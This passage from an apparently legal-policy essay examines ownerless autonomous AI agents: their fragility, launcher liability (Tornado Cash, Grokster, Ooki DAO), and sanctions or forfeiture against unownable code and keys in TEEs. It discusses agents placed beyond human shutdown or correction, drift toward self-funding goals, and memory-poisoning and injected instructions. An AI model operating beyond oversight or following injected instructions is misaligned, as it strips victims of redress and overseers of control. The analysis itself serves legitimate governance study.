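Accounts are a particular problem because a platform can change its terms after the agent launches. Hu and Rong report that X required a verified phone number for accounts using its developer tools and limited every account to 2,400 posts a day. In April 2025 X also banned "inauthentic" accounts and behaviour. An agent can comply with the posting limit by itself, but somebody has to keep the phone number, and if the number lapses, there may be nobody who can restore the account.

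Other companies' software also changes. As Hu and colleagues point out, an agent that uses a company's model stops if the company retires the interface the agent connects to. An agent that runs its own open-weight model avoids this failure, but it still has to use websites, exchanges and compute marketplaces that may change how programs connect to them. A capable agent could rewrite its own code to adapt, unless the launcher has locked it.

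Suzuki's 2026 prototype shows that even a very small agent can need outside help. It ran on a test version of the Solana blockchain, and its neural network had only 416 weights, which the program calculated from the agent's private key. The blockchain checked at every step that the weights matched the key, so nobody could substitute a different network. The agent ran for 2.36 days, during which its host had to resume it twice. In an extension of the experiment, the protocol charged the agent for each of 168 steps and would not have continued if its account had been empty. Suzuki modelled the agent's spending but not any income. He also notes that whoever runs the agent's single host could halt or seize it.

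Humans also maintained Spore.fun. The developers wrote the patches against snipers, and Hu and Rong's 2025 study mentions a "kill switch" that let them terminate any agent at will. This conflicts with their 2026 description of a platform whose developers could not end an agent after deployment. If the earlier account is right, Spore.fun's agents were not fully ownerless at any point in the period the survival record covers.

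Attackers can also exploit the lack of an owner. At Spore.fun, people repeated an insult to an agent until its stored memories, which an owner could delete, led it to repeat the insult. Theft of the agent's private key is worse, because an endowment that should have lasted seven years can be gone in a minute and no bank will reverse the payment. Dividing the money among several keys limits the loss, but each key needs protection.

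Even if nothing breaks, a model that could win an agent customers in its first year may be too slow or inaccurate to win any in its third, when competitors use better ones. The agent could download a newer open-weight model, and Qu and colleagues describe a procedure for such changes: propose an update, test it, deploy it, watch the results, and go back to the old version if they are worse. They also warn that attempts at self-improvement can damage abilities the agent already had. With no owner to check the tests, a bad update might cause harm before the agent reversed it.

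Hu and Fangting argue that an unsupervised agent's behaviour drifts towards whatever keeps it funded, because agents that do something less profitable run out of money. This gives a launcher who cares what the agent does another reason to worry about updates. Fixing the model permanently can reduce the drift, but it leaves the agent with an ageing model.

An agent with money could hire people to maintain it. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform through which agents can already pay people for physical tasks. Hiring a stranger to repair the agent's software is riskier, because someone with enough access to fix it may also be able to steal its money.

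A new donation can restart an agent that has run out of money only if enough of the agent remains. Costanza's contract stays on the blockchain and can use the donation to pay a new operator to run the model. But when an agent that rented one computer stops paying, the computer's owner can wipe the machine for the next customer. If the only copy of the agent's private key was on that machine, any money donated afterwards is lost.

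## Whether giving up control ends the launcher's liability

Giving up control does not by itself end a launcher's liability. Courts in the United States and the Netherlands have convicted developers of a system whose core they could no longer change, partly because they had chosen to build it that way and partly because they kept running a business around it. No court seems to have ruled yet on a launcher who releases an agent, keeps nothing and never comes back. US officials have moved towards protecting developers who control nothing, at least in cryptocurrency.

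### The argument from lack of control

A launcher who relies on this defence reasons as follows:

1. A person is liable for a harm only if they could control its cause when the harm happened.
2. The launcher had no control over the agent at that time.
3. Therefore the launcher is not liable.

A launcher can sometimes prove that they lack control, for example by transferring an admin power to the zero address. The claim that lacking control ends liability is harder to defend, although it has respectable support. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises his argument that manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but a machine that learns may act in ways its manufacturer can neither foresee nor control. On this argument, society must either ban the machine or accept that nobody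 is responsible for some of what it does. Krook extends the argument to the users of AI agents, who can't fully predict them either, since an agent may make mistakes or follow instructions that a stranger has slipped into its data.

The manufacturer Matthias describes wants a useful machine and loses some control of it as a side effect of letting it learn. That manufacturer can argue that nobody could have built the same machine and kept full control of it. The launcher of an ownerless agent gives up control on purpose, possibly to avoid liability, and usually can't make that argument because leaving the off switch in place would have been easy.

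A launcher who has no control over an AI agent could fairly argue that the two have no agency relationship in the legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the standard American definition, under which an agent agrees to act on another person's behalf and subject to that person's control. This kind of relationship is largely why an employer can owe damages for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong. But people are also liable for their own carelessness, and releasing the AI agent was the launcher's own act.

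### Responsibility spread across the layers

Hu and Rong argue that the systems beneath a sovereign agent widen the gap. A cable company carries data without examining it. Validators process transactions without asking what they are for, and the owner of a machine with a TEE can't see the program she is hosting. Each has a good reason not to answer for what happens in the layers above, and the agent at the top isn't a legal person. Hu and Rong conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates" from layer to layer.

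They compare this with what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When a large organisation causes harm, each official may have contributed or known so little that none individually deserves the blame. An organisation at least has a hierarchy to examine, whereas the machine owners, validators and cable companies that keep an agent running may have no relationship with one another.

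This argument is persuasive for suppliers such as a cable company, which didn't choose to carry this particular agent. The launcher's position is different because the launcher chose the agent, its instructions and the systems that protect it. A person who knowingly assembled the whole arrangement can be at fault even if the other contributors are innocent.

Hu and Rong partly concede this. They cite an earlier paper they wrote with Janna Tay on why ordinary regulation fails against decentralized agents. One reason is that regulators may identify and punish the people who deployed an agent and still be unable to stop it. That is a serious problem for the agent's victims, but Hu, Rong and Tay assume in describing it that regulators can punish the deployers.

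### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

Philosophers usually answer the launcher with the tracing principle, which holds that a person who knowingly removes their own ability to prevent a harm is responsible for the harm because of that earlier choice. Suppose a man drinks ten beers, drives home and hits a cyclist. He may have been unable to brake in time once the cyclist appeared, but people still hold him responsible because he could have stopped drinking or left the car where it was. Aristotle made the same point in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he approved of doubling the penalty for offences committed while drunk.

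Courts have applied similar reasoning to people who were unconscious. In 1955 Emil Decina had an epileptic seizure while driving in Buffalo, and his car killed four children. The following year, New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge him with criminal negligence. He had no control over the car during the seizure, but he knew he was prone to seizures and had decided to drive.

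Releasing a dangerous animal is a closer comparison, since the animal makes its own decisions afterwards. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, with a few exceptions, even if the keeper was careful. A keeper who stops owning or possessing the animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes one. So a man who opens his tiger's cage and walks away is still liable if it injures someone. The Act covers only animals, and a court couldn't simply apply it to AI agents, but it shows that a legislature can make people liable for something they no longer own or control.

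Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen the harm when they made the earlier choice. The philosopher Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often couldn't. In one of his examples, a middle manager is cruel to the employees he dismisses because, at fifteen, he deliberately made himself into a jerk to become popular. He could hardly have foreseen those dismissals at the time.

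How much a launcher could foresee depends on the agent. Decina needed to know only that a driver who has seizures may hit somebody, not which children he would hit. Likewise, someone who tells an agent to earn as much as it can, gives it broad access to the internet and removes every check can foresee fraud without knowing who the victims will be. The builder of an agent like Costanza, which can do little besides donate and invest, can foresee much less harm. If Costanza caused harm in some bizarre way, its builder might well escape liability, but mainly because he had been careful.

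American negligence law has a formula for this kind of care, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is careless if they omit a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose keeping an emergency switch would cost a launcher $2,000 a year, and without it the agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 million in damage that the switch would prevent. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, which is more than the switch costs, so leaving it out is careless under the formula, and giving up control in this way may itself make the launcher liable.

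The formula can also favour the launcher, because keeping a switch can itself cause harm. Before May 2020, anyone who gained control of Tornado Cash's admin power could have taken its users' deposits. A developer who gives up such a power to protect customers is in a much better position than one who gives it up so that victims have nobody to complain to.

Tracing leaves some of Matthias's gap open in criminal law, because some crimes require intent and a launcher may only have been careless. The charge against Decina reflected that he had been careless but hadn't intended to kill anyone. Fraud generally requires an intention to deceive. If an agent devises a fraud that its launcher neither wanted nor expected, a court might order the launcher to pay damages for carelessness but have no basis for a fraud conviction.

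### Software built around copyright law

Programmers tried a version of the launcher's argument in the early 2000s. Napster, a music-swapping service, kept an index on its own computers of which users had which songs, but the songs stayed on the users' machines. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Napster was probably liable for copyright infringement because it knew about infringing files and could have blocked them from the index.

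The next generation of software therefore had no such index. Computers running Grokster or Morpheus passed search requests to one another. The companies that distributed these programs couldn't see what any user was copying, and users could have kept swapping files even if the companies had closed.

Tim Wu, a law professor, analysed this strategy in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003). A group that dislikes a law can lobby to change it, or it can design software to which the law doesn't effectively apply. Wu compared the programmers who do this to tax lawyers looking for loopholes. Copyright was vulnerable because owners had always enforced it against a small number of intermediaries, such as publishers and broadcasters, since suing millions of individuals costs too much. File-sharing programmers tried to build systems without an intermediary, but searches were slower and less reliable without a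 central index.

At first, two lower courts ruled for Grokster and StreamCast, the company behind Morpheus, because their software had lawful uses and the companies couldn't block infringement when they learned of it. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that result in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Under its inducement rule, anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps, is liable for the infringement that follows.

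The Court found plenty of evidence of that object. Both companies had pursued former Napster users, neither had tried to develop a filter, and both sold advertising, so they earned more as use of the software grew. The Court added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough on its own. Grokster settled later that year for $50 million and closed, and StreamCast lost in the trial court in 2006, but the file-sharing networks continued without either company.

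Under *Grokster*, a distributor's purpose matters more than its later control over the software. A launcher who advertises an agent as a way to commit fraud without consequences would be providing evidence of an unlawful purpose. But *Grokster*'s inducement rule is part of copyright law, and people can avoid liability under it if they distribute uncontrollable software for honest purposes and say so.

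### The founders who gave their protocol to the community

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, an American company whose blockchain protocol let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. The company held the protocol's admin keys. US law requires businesses that offer such trades to the public to register and to check their customers' identities, but bZeroX had done neither.

In August 2021 bZeroX transferred control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group whose members vote with tokens on how to run a protocol. The DAO later took the name Ooki DAO. Before the transfer, a founder explained its purpose to the community: when regulators asked them to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do".

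The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading, quoted this statement when it acted against Bean, Kistner and their company in September 2022. They settled for a $250,000 penalty, and the settlement covered the periods both before and after the transfer. The CFTC treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a legal category that also includes many small clubs. It held Bean and Kistner personally liable as members because they had voted with their tokens.

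The CFTC sued the DAO itself on the same day. The DAO never appeared in court, and in June 2023 a federal judge in California ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

A settlement and a judgment against an absent defendant are weak precedents, since nobody argued the defense to the end. The transfer also left people in control, because Ooki DAO's token holders could still change the protocol. It may even have exposed more people to liability. After a thief stole about $55 million from the protocol in 2021, customers sued, and in 2023 a federal judge in San Diego allowed them to argue that the token holders were partners. In an ordinary partnership, each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts.

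A launcher who wanted nobody to be liable would therefore do better with an immutable contract than with a vote. But Tornado Cash had both, and two of its three founders have still stood trial.

### The case against Roman Storm

US authorities arrested Roman Storm on 23 August 2023, the day prosecutors unsealed an indictment against him and Roman Semenov, who has not stood trial. According to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025), Storm faced three charges:

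- conspiracy to commit money laundering
- conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business
- conspiracy to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions.

Storm argued before the trial that he couldn't have transmitted money he never controlled. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges in September 2024, holding that the law on money transmission doesn't require control of the money. If higher courts agree, having no control over the money will not be a defence to this offence.

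The prosecutors also had evidence that didn't depend on the pools. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the founders paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million in profits. Storm continued after the FBI publicly attributed the Ronin hack, a large theft, to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

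By then the founders had added a filter to the website to block sanctioned addresses, but users could bypass it by using the contracts directly. The filter helped both sides' arguments, since it showed that the founders still controlled a website many customers used, but also that this control couldn't have stopped a determined thief.

In May 2025 the prosecutors dropped the part of the money-transmission charge about failing to register the business, but kept the allegation that the business moved money Storm knew came from crime. On 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury convicted him of this charge, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The jurors couldn't agree on the other two charges, each of which carries up to twenty years.

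The jury's deadlock doesn't show that any juror accepted the argument about control. Storm has asked Judge Failla to acquit him despite the verdict, and his motion is still pending. The retrial on the two undecided charges is set for April 2027.

All three charges were for conspiracy. The offence lies mainly in the agreement, and people can agree on a crime while they still control everything. Moneyness' *I didn't launder the cash, your honor. The robot did* (2024), a blog post about the Tornado Cash cases, explains in a reply to a reader that Storm's alleged partners in the conspiracy were his fellow founders and the relayers, so prosecutors didn't need to show that he had ever dealt with the hackers. Similarly, if three people agree to release an agent that will defraud strangers, destroying the key afterwards doesn't undo their agreement. Someone who launches an agent alone can't be guilty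 of conspiring with it, at least while the law doesn't treat it as a person.

Still, the jury convicted someone who had kept working on the service and earning from it for two years after the pools became immutable. It might have seen Storm differently if he had published the pools in May 2020, given away the website and taken no more money.

### The case against Alexey Pertsev

The Dutch judgment against Storm's colleague Alexey Pertsev comes closer to that situation, because the court addressed the decision to make the pools immutable. Dutch police arrested Pertsev in August 2022. On 14 May 2024 the district court of Oost-Brabant convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It also confiscated his Porsche and about €1.9 million in cryptocurrency, according to the court's summary, De Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence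 for laundering billions of dollars*.

Pertsev said that he had wanted to provide privacy, that users were responsible for any abuse, and that the technology made it impossible for him to prevent it. The court applied the tracing principle, answering that if he had wanted the ability to act against abuse, "then he should have built it in". According to a passage from the judgment in Wombatech's *Tornado Cash developer convicted*, the contracts' autonomous and unstoppable nature did not excuse Pertsev, because it resulted from "conscious choices made by the designers".

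Handing Tornado Cash over to a DAO in December 2020 did not help the defendant either. The basic operation of the pools was already fixed, so the court treated the founders' original design as decisive, regardless of who governed the rest. According to heise online's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash*, the court also found that the founders still controlled the votes.

The court also had evidence that Pertsev knew stolen money was reaching Tornado Cash. He took part in chat groups that discussed thefts and the money's arrival in the service, and he kept developing it until his arrest. When victims and investigators contacted him, he told them he could do nothing.

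Judith de Boer, a Dutch lawyer who later took on Pertsev's appeal, criticised the judgment two days after it appeared, in *Tornado Cash: The developer as co-perpetrator of money laundering* (2024). She objects that the court treated the software as if it had committed the crime itself and then held its makers responsible for what it did. She writes that under Dutch law only people, and sometimes legal entities such as companies, can commit crimes. Dutch law also requires co-perpetrators to work together closely and consciously, and Pertsev had no contact with the thieves who deposited the money.

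Her argument about timing is the most relevant to an ownerless agent. A criminal conviction normally requires that a person knew enough when they acted. If Pertsev's crime was to design unstoppable pools in 2019 and 2020, then what he read in chat groups in 2022 came too late to show what he knew when he acted. If his crime was to continue working on the service in 2022, de Boer asks what he could have done about the transactions, since nobody could stop the pools. The court relied on its view that everybody knew criminals used mixers, citing, among other things, a 2017 classification by the Dutch Financial Intelligence Unit that treats mixer use as a sign of money laundering. De Boer doubts that this was common knowledge in 2019.

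Her objection seems strong for developers who learn about abuse only after giving up control. It wouldn't help a launcher who expected the abuse from the beginning, since that person had the knowledge while still in control. It is therefore most likely to help launchers who honestly believed their agent would be harmless.

Pertsev's appeal is pending. He left detention in early 2025 to prepare for it. DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), a report by an advocacy group that supports him, says the court has not announced a hearing date. It also says the moderator of a 2026 panel hoped for a hearing in 2027.

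The appeal may depend on the website as much as on the pools. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025) describes a preliminary hearing as recalled by Sjors Provoost, a Bitcoin developer who attended. Prosecutors had said that most transactions went through the website, over which the developers may have had some control. The evidence was 123 records of one relayer's activity during one week, which the defence argued was too little to show how criminals used the service. These details may decide the case if the appeal court requires proof that Pertsev could have stopped the thieves, but they matter much less if it accepts the first court's reasoning about design.

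### Whether publishing uncontrollable code is a crime

Pertsev's supporters argue that the verdict threatens anyone who writes software. At the 2026 panel, de Boer asked whether a person should be responsible forever for what strangers do with code that nobody can change. She said that nobody raids a car manufacturer's office when a criminal escapes in one of its cars. Readers of the Moneyness post make similar comparisons to CD burners, encryption and password-cracking programs, which security researchers need and criminals also use.

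Moneyness replies that the law has long treated financial services differently from other products, and that Pertsev helped build one. A money launderer can't avoid liability by hiring underlings to handle the cash. If using code were a defence, any launderer could escape liability by automating his business.

The post compares the founders with Jonathan Wild, who dominated London's trade in stolen goods in the 1710s. In 1692 England had made it a crime to knowingly receive stolen property. Wild avoided this law by never touching the goods. He told thieves to keep them, found the victims, and arranged the return for a reward. In 1718 Parliament made it a crime to take such rewards without prosecuting the thief, and Wild was hanged under that law in 1725.

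Wild's story is less discouraging for launchers than it seems, because his method kept him safe for years, and he was caught only because he continued after Parliament outlawed it. Releasing an agent, by contrast, takes one day, and most legal systems don't apply new criminal laws to past acts. A launcher who had really finished before the law changed might therefore be safe from prosecution under the new law, though not under older laws against fraud or theft.

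A reader called Bruno asks what would happen if Pertsev had only written the code and put it on a public website, and somebody else had put it on the blockchain. Moneyness's author thinks the charge would probably fall on the other person, provided that Pertsev didn't work with them or collect royalties. The newsletter writer Molly White notes a similar distinction in American law. Lower US courts have held that writing code is protected speech, so it matters a good deal whether a defendant wrote a mixer or operated one. She thinks Dutch prosecutors tried to avoid blaming Pertsev for writing code, but that the judge blurred the distinction by remarking on what Pertsev should have built in.

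A launcher gives the agent its money and instructions and starts it, which goes beyond the speech that these decisions protect. A programmer who publishes a general toolkit for building agents has a much better defence than a person who uses it to launch one.

Several US policies favour developers who have no control:

- In 2019 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network distinguished between people who provide a mixing service, who count as money transmitters, and people who merely supply the software, who don't.
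- In April 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for their users' acts or for unwitting breaches of regulations.
- In August 2025, two weeks after Storm's conviction, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the department's Criminal Division, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. Where software is truly decentralized and a developer has no custody or control of users' assets, he said, the department would not approve new charges of the kind on which the jury had convicted Storm.
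- The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which the House of Representatives passed in July 2025 as part of a larger bill on cryptocurrency markets, would prevent regulators from treating a developer as a money transmitter if the developer can't move users' assets without somebody else's approval.

Giving up control could take a developer outside the rules on money transmission, so the launcher's argument is partly right. But the protection is narrow. Galeotti's promise applies only to developers without ill intent, a later administration can withdraw it, and the department is still pursuing Storm. The bill concerns money transmission, so it wouldn't protect someone whose agent blackmails people or breaks into computers.

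As a compromise, Moneyness proposes letting developers build and earn money from automatic privacy services if they make a genuine effort to screen out criminal funds. This would be hard to combine with giving up control. A filter would miss every theft that happened after its release unless someone updated its list of stolen funds, and whoever did that would have some power over the service.

### Laws written for AI

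California bars part of the launcher's argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil lawsuit who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute doesn't make the launcher liable, however. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, such as carelessness, and the defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. For example, a launcher could argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm, or that a stranger tricked the agent. "I could no longer stop it" is a slightly different defence from "it acted autonomously", and courts will have to decide how far the ban extends to it. The law also has no effect on criminal trials, and it is of little use to a victim who can't find the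 launcher.

Krook wants to go further in criminal law by making users strictly liable, without proof of intent, when an agent commits a crime that was a commonly known risk. He also proposes separate offences for those who knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. Strict liability would close much of the gap that tracing leaves, but it would also punish some people who meant no harm. His discussion of anonymous users shows the limit of any such rule, since a court can't convict someone it can't identify.

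The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that businesses place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. In complicated technical cases, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both if the injured person shows that they are likely.

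The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so most victims of an agent's fraud would need to sue under another law.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect results from a software update, or from the lack of a necessary security update, that was within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a manufacturer that had destroyed the only admin key could argue that a missing update was beyond its control.

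The victim could answer that a product nobody can repair was defective from the first day. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to learn or acquire new features after release. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Such a product is almost exactly Matthias's learning machine, and the EU has placed the risk on its maker.

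This directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside any commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes an agent's code for free is not liable under it. If a company builds that code into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the defects. TheFOSS exemption no longer applies if the supplier charges for the software, or supplies it in exchange for personal data used for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or reliability.

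The exemption is likely to help launchers with political or artistic aims more than those who want money. An artist who publishes a free agent and earns nothing from it may fall outside the directive, while someone whose contract pays them a tenth of the agent's income looks much more like a business. Even if the launcher counts as a business, a victim might have to show that the launcher supplied a product to someone. The directive is written for software that someone provides for others to use, and an agent that nobody bought or installed doesn't fit that description well.

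The directive also addresses cases where a victim can't get compensation because no one is liable, or because the liable business has gone bankrupt or ceased to exist. Member states may, but don't have to, pay these victims from existing or new compensation schemes, preferably without using public money.

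## Whether the law can sanction, seize or sue what nobody owns

Courts and governments can act against most parts of an ownerless agent, because somebody owns the machines it runs on, and its cryptocurrency is property even if nobody claims it. The main exception so far is immutable code, which a US appeals court ruled in 2024 is not covered by the country's principal sanctions law. But winning the right to an agent's money is often easier than collecting it, and the money may cover only a tiny part of the harm.

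### What the sanctions law lets the government block

The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash mainly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Under the act, a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat may block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Blocking freezes the property and forbids Americans to deal in it. A later law extends these powers to people the president designates for certain dealings with North Korea. The Treasury used both laws because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen cryptocurrency through the mixer, though it never claimed that North Korea owned or controlled the software.

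The Treasury therefore needed a foreign person or organization, some property, and an interest in that property held by the person or organization. The six users who sued said the Treasury had none of the three. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas sided with the Treasury in its *Order* (2023), holding that Tornado Cash was an organization, that the contracts were property, and that the DAO had an interest in them because it profited from the services they ran.

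### Why immutable contracts failed the test

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. In *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), Judge Don Willett considered only whether the contracts were property. His argument runs as follows:

1. Judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves. They used to defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024.
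2. IEEPA doesn't define property, so the word has its ordinary meaning. Dictionaries from around 1977 define it as something a person can own, and the Treasury's own brief used a similar definition.
3. Ownership requires at least some control, and one of an owner's most important rights is to keep other people out.
4. Since the developers gave up their powers in 2020, nobody can change the pools, remove them or keep anyone from using them.
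5. Nobody can own the pools, so they aren't property and the Treasury can't block them.

The Treasury also argued that the pools were property because its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that a contract is an agreement between at least two parties, whereas someone who uses an immutable pool deals only with code. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anybody with a coin. A vending machine's owner can restock it, unplug it or take it away, but nobody can do any of that to the pools. Willett also held that the pools are tools people use to provide a service, not a service themselves, because a service involves human effort.

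The Treasury also compared the contracts to patents, which are intangible but can be owned. Willett replied that somebody holds the rights to a patent, whereas the pools did not entitle their creators to anything. The fees that some token holders received came through a separate, changeable contract. Someone who launches an agent with an immutable contract that pays them a tenth of its income forever would be in a weaker position, because that payment looks much like a royalty.

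### What the court left open

Willett did not rule on changeable contracts, but he wrote that developers can disconnect them and that some smart contracts can be owned in that sense. Levin and colleagues conclude that the Treasury may still be able to sanction changeable contracts.

He also left open whether Tornado Cash was an organization and whether it had an interest in the pools. At the hearing, another judge, Edith Jones, had doubted the Treasury's broad idea of an organization. She asked whether the people in the courtroom would form a "Rolex entity" if they all wore Rolex watches, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

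The Treasury tried to keep these questions open. On 18 March 2025 it asked the district court to limit the judgment to the immutable contracts, or to give it time to lift the sanctions. Three days later it lifted them, saying it had exercised its "discretion". The U.S. Department of Justice told the court the same day, in its *Notice* (2025), that the case was now moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. The users objected that the Treasury could impose the sanctions again.

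The judge ruled for the users, finding the sanctions unlawful and barring the government from enforcing them, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025). DL News' *Tornado Cash prevails in court as judge bars new sanctions* describes the order more broadly, as a ban on ever sanctioning the protocol again. Roman Semenov, the founder who has not stood trial, stayed on the sanctions list under the North Korea program.

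No appeals court besides the Fifth Circuit has ruled on the question, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree with Willett. Coin Center had brought a similar case in the Eleventh Circuit, but the two sides agreed to end it after the Treasury lifted the sanctions. NASCUS's *Court ends Coin Center-US Treasury Appeal Over Tornado Cash* (2025) reports that the court also vacated the lower court's ruling, which had favoured the Treasury.

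### Criticisms of the ruling

Inverse Condemnation (2024), a blog on property law, accepts the court's conclusion but doubts that traditional ideas of property fit immutable contracts at all. Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of rights, such as the rights to use a thing, sell it and exclude others. Everyone has the right to use an immutable contract, but nobody has the other rights.

Many users stayed away from the pools while the sanctions were in force, so the ruling may matter more than the law firm Troutman (2025) suggests. Troutman's view is that it may change very little, since nobody could stop the pools whether or not the sanctions were lawful. Reed Smith, another law firm, points out in *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions* that prosecutors can avoid the question of property by charging people with conspiracy, as they did with the mixer's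 founders.

A more serious objection is that the ruling rewards developers for destroying controls such as an emergency switch, since doing so puts the contract beyond the reach of sanctions. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation requiring DAOs' smart contracts to be upgradable instead. A DAO that complies may bring its contracts back under the Treasury's sanctions power.

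Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the law, but said that only Congress could fix them. Congress could do so by letting the president forbid transactions with a named program, whether or not anyone can own it. Some existing powers don't depend on property either. Under the USA PATRIOT Act, the Treasury can impose special rules on a whole class of transactions it considers a money-laundering risk, and in October 2023 it proposed doing this for mixing. A launcher who relies on *Van Loon* depends on the wording of one 1977 statute, and the agent may still be running long after Congress has changed it.

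### Which parts of an agent somebody can own

An agent contains much more than immutable code:

| Part of the agent | Can somebody own it? | Whom or what a court can act against |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable contract | No, according to *Van Loon* | The people who use it or profit from it |
| Changeable contract | Probably | Whoever holds the admin key |
| Cryptocurrency at an ordinary address | Yes | The coins, or a token's issuer |
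| Rented machines | Yes, and somebody does | The machines or their owners |
| Accounts and web addresses | The provider controls them | The platform or registrar |

The ruling depends on whether anyone could own a thing, not whether anyone does. A banknote lying in the street may have no identifiable owner, but it is still property. Likewise, a launcher who wipes the key to an immutable contract may make the contract unownable, but the agent's bitcoins can still be owned. Similarly, Levy argues in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the government can no longer ban the Bitcoin network under IEEPA because nobody controls it, yet governments routinely seize individual bitcoins.

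Money inside an immutable contract is a harder case. Each depositor in a Tornado Cash pool can withdraw with a secret note, so the depositors arguably still own their money. Costanza, the charitable agent, keeps its treasury in a contract that moves money only on the model's instructions. If nobody can override that contract, a launcher might extend Willett's reasoning to argue that money beyond everyone's control is as unownable as the contract's code. That argument would no longer apply once the money reached a charity or an operator, who would own it.

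IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest might protect an ownerless agent better than the definition of property does. Suppose the Treasury wants to block an ordinary address that only the agent can use. The coins there are property, but a foreign country or national must also have an interest in them. If the launcher kept no share and the law doesn't treat the agent as a person, there may be nobody with such an interest. If the agent pays part of its income to a foreign launcher, the launcher has one.

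### Suing a thing

Sanctions are one way to act against property. Another is an action in rem, in which a plaintiff or a government sues a thing, such as a ship or a sum of money, instead of a person. Courts developed these actions partly because ships can do a lot of damage in places where their owners have never been.

In 1863 the steamship *China* left New York under a pilot whom local law required it to take, and sank the brig *Kentucky* in a collision. The pilot was at fault, and the *China*'s owners had not chosen him. In *The China* (1868), the Supreme Court held the ship liable anyway, so the brig's owners could recover their loss from the ship's value. An injured party who sues in rem may therefore not need to prove that the owner did anything wrong.

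Governments use the same procedure against money. In *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency* (2006), the defendant was cash that police had found in a cooler in a rental car in Nebraska. They found no drugs, and the driver said he had meant to buy a truck with it. A federal appeals court still found it likely that the cash was connected to drug trafficking and let the government keep it.

In this procedure, called civil forfeiture, the government publishes a notice, and anyone who claims the property can contest the case in court. If nobody does, the government can usually win by default, provided it has shown a link to a crime. An owner could hire a lawyer to dispute that link, but an ownerless agent probably can't if Adrian McCullagh is right that AI systems have no legal personality and can't hold property. So having no owner makes the agent's money easier to forfeit, at least in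 theory.

### When nobody can hand over the key

The largest forfeitures of cryptocurrency have depended on people who gave up their keys or left them where police could find them. In November 2020 the US government sued roughly 69,370 bitcoins, then worth about $1 billion, which a hacker had stolen years earlier from Silk Road, the online black market. The government knew who the hacker was but referred to the hacker only as "Individual X". Individual X had agreed to transfer the coins, so the government held them from the start of the case. Several other people claimed the coins, but all of them lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the last appeal in October 2024.

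In early 2021, prosecutors in Kempten, Bavaria, announced that they had confiscated more than 1,700 bitcoins, worth over €50 million, from a man who had secretly used other people's computers to produce them. The prosecutors had the legal right to the coins but couldn't spend them, because the man had served his prison sentence without revealing the password and the police had failed to guess it.

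A judge can sometimes jail a person who refuses to reveal a key, but that threat is useless if the key exists only inside a TEE. The court could instead order the machine's owner to surrender the machine, and experts could then try to break into the TEE. If they succeeded, the government could move the coins to its own address. If they destroyed the chip in the attempt and no other copy of the key existed, nobody could ever spend the coins again, even to repay the agent's victims.

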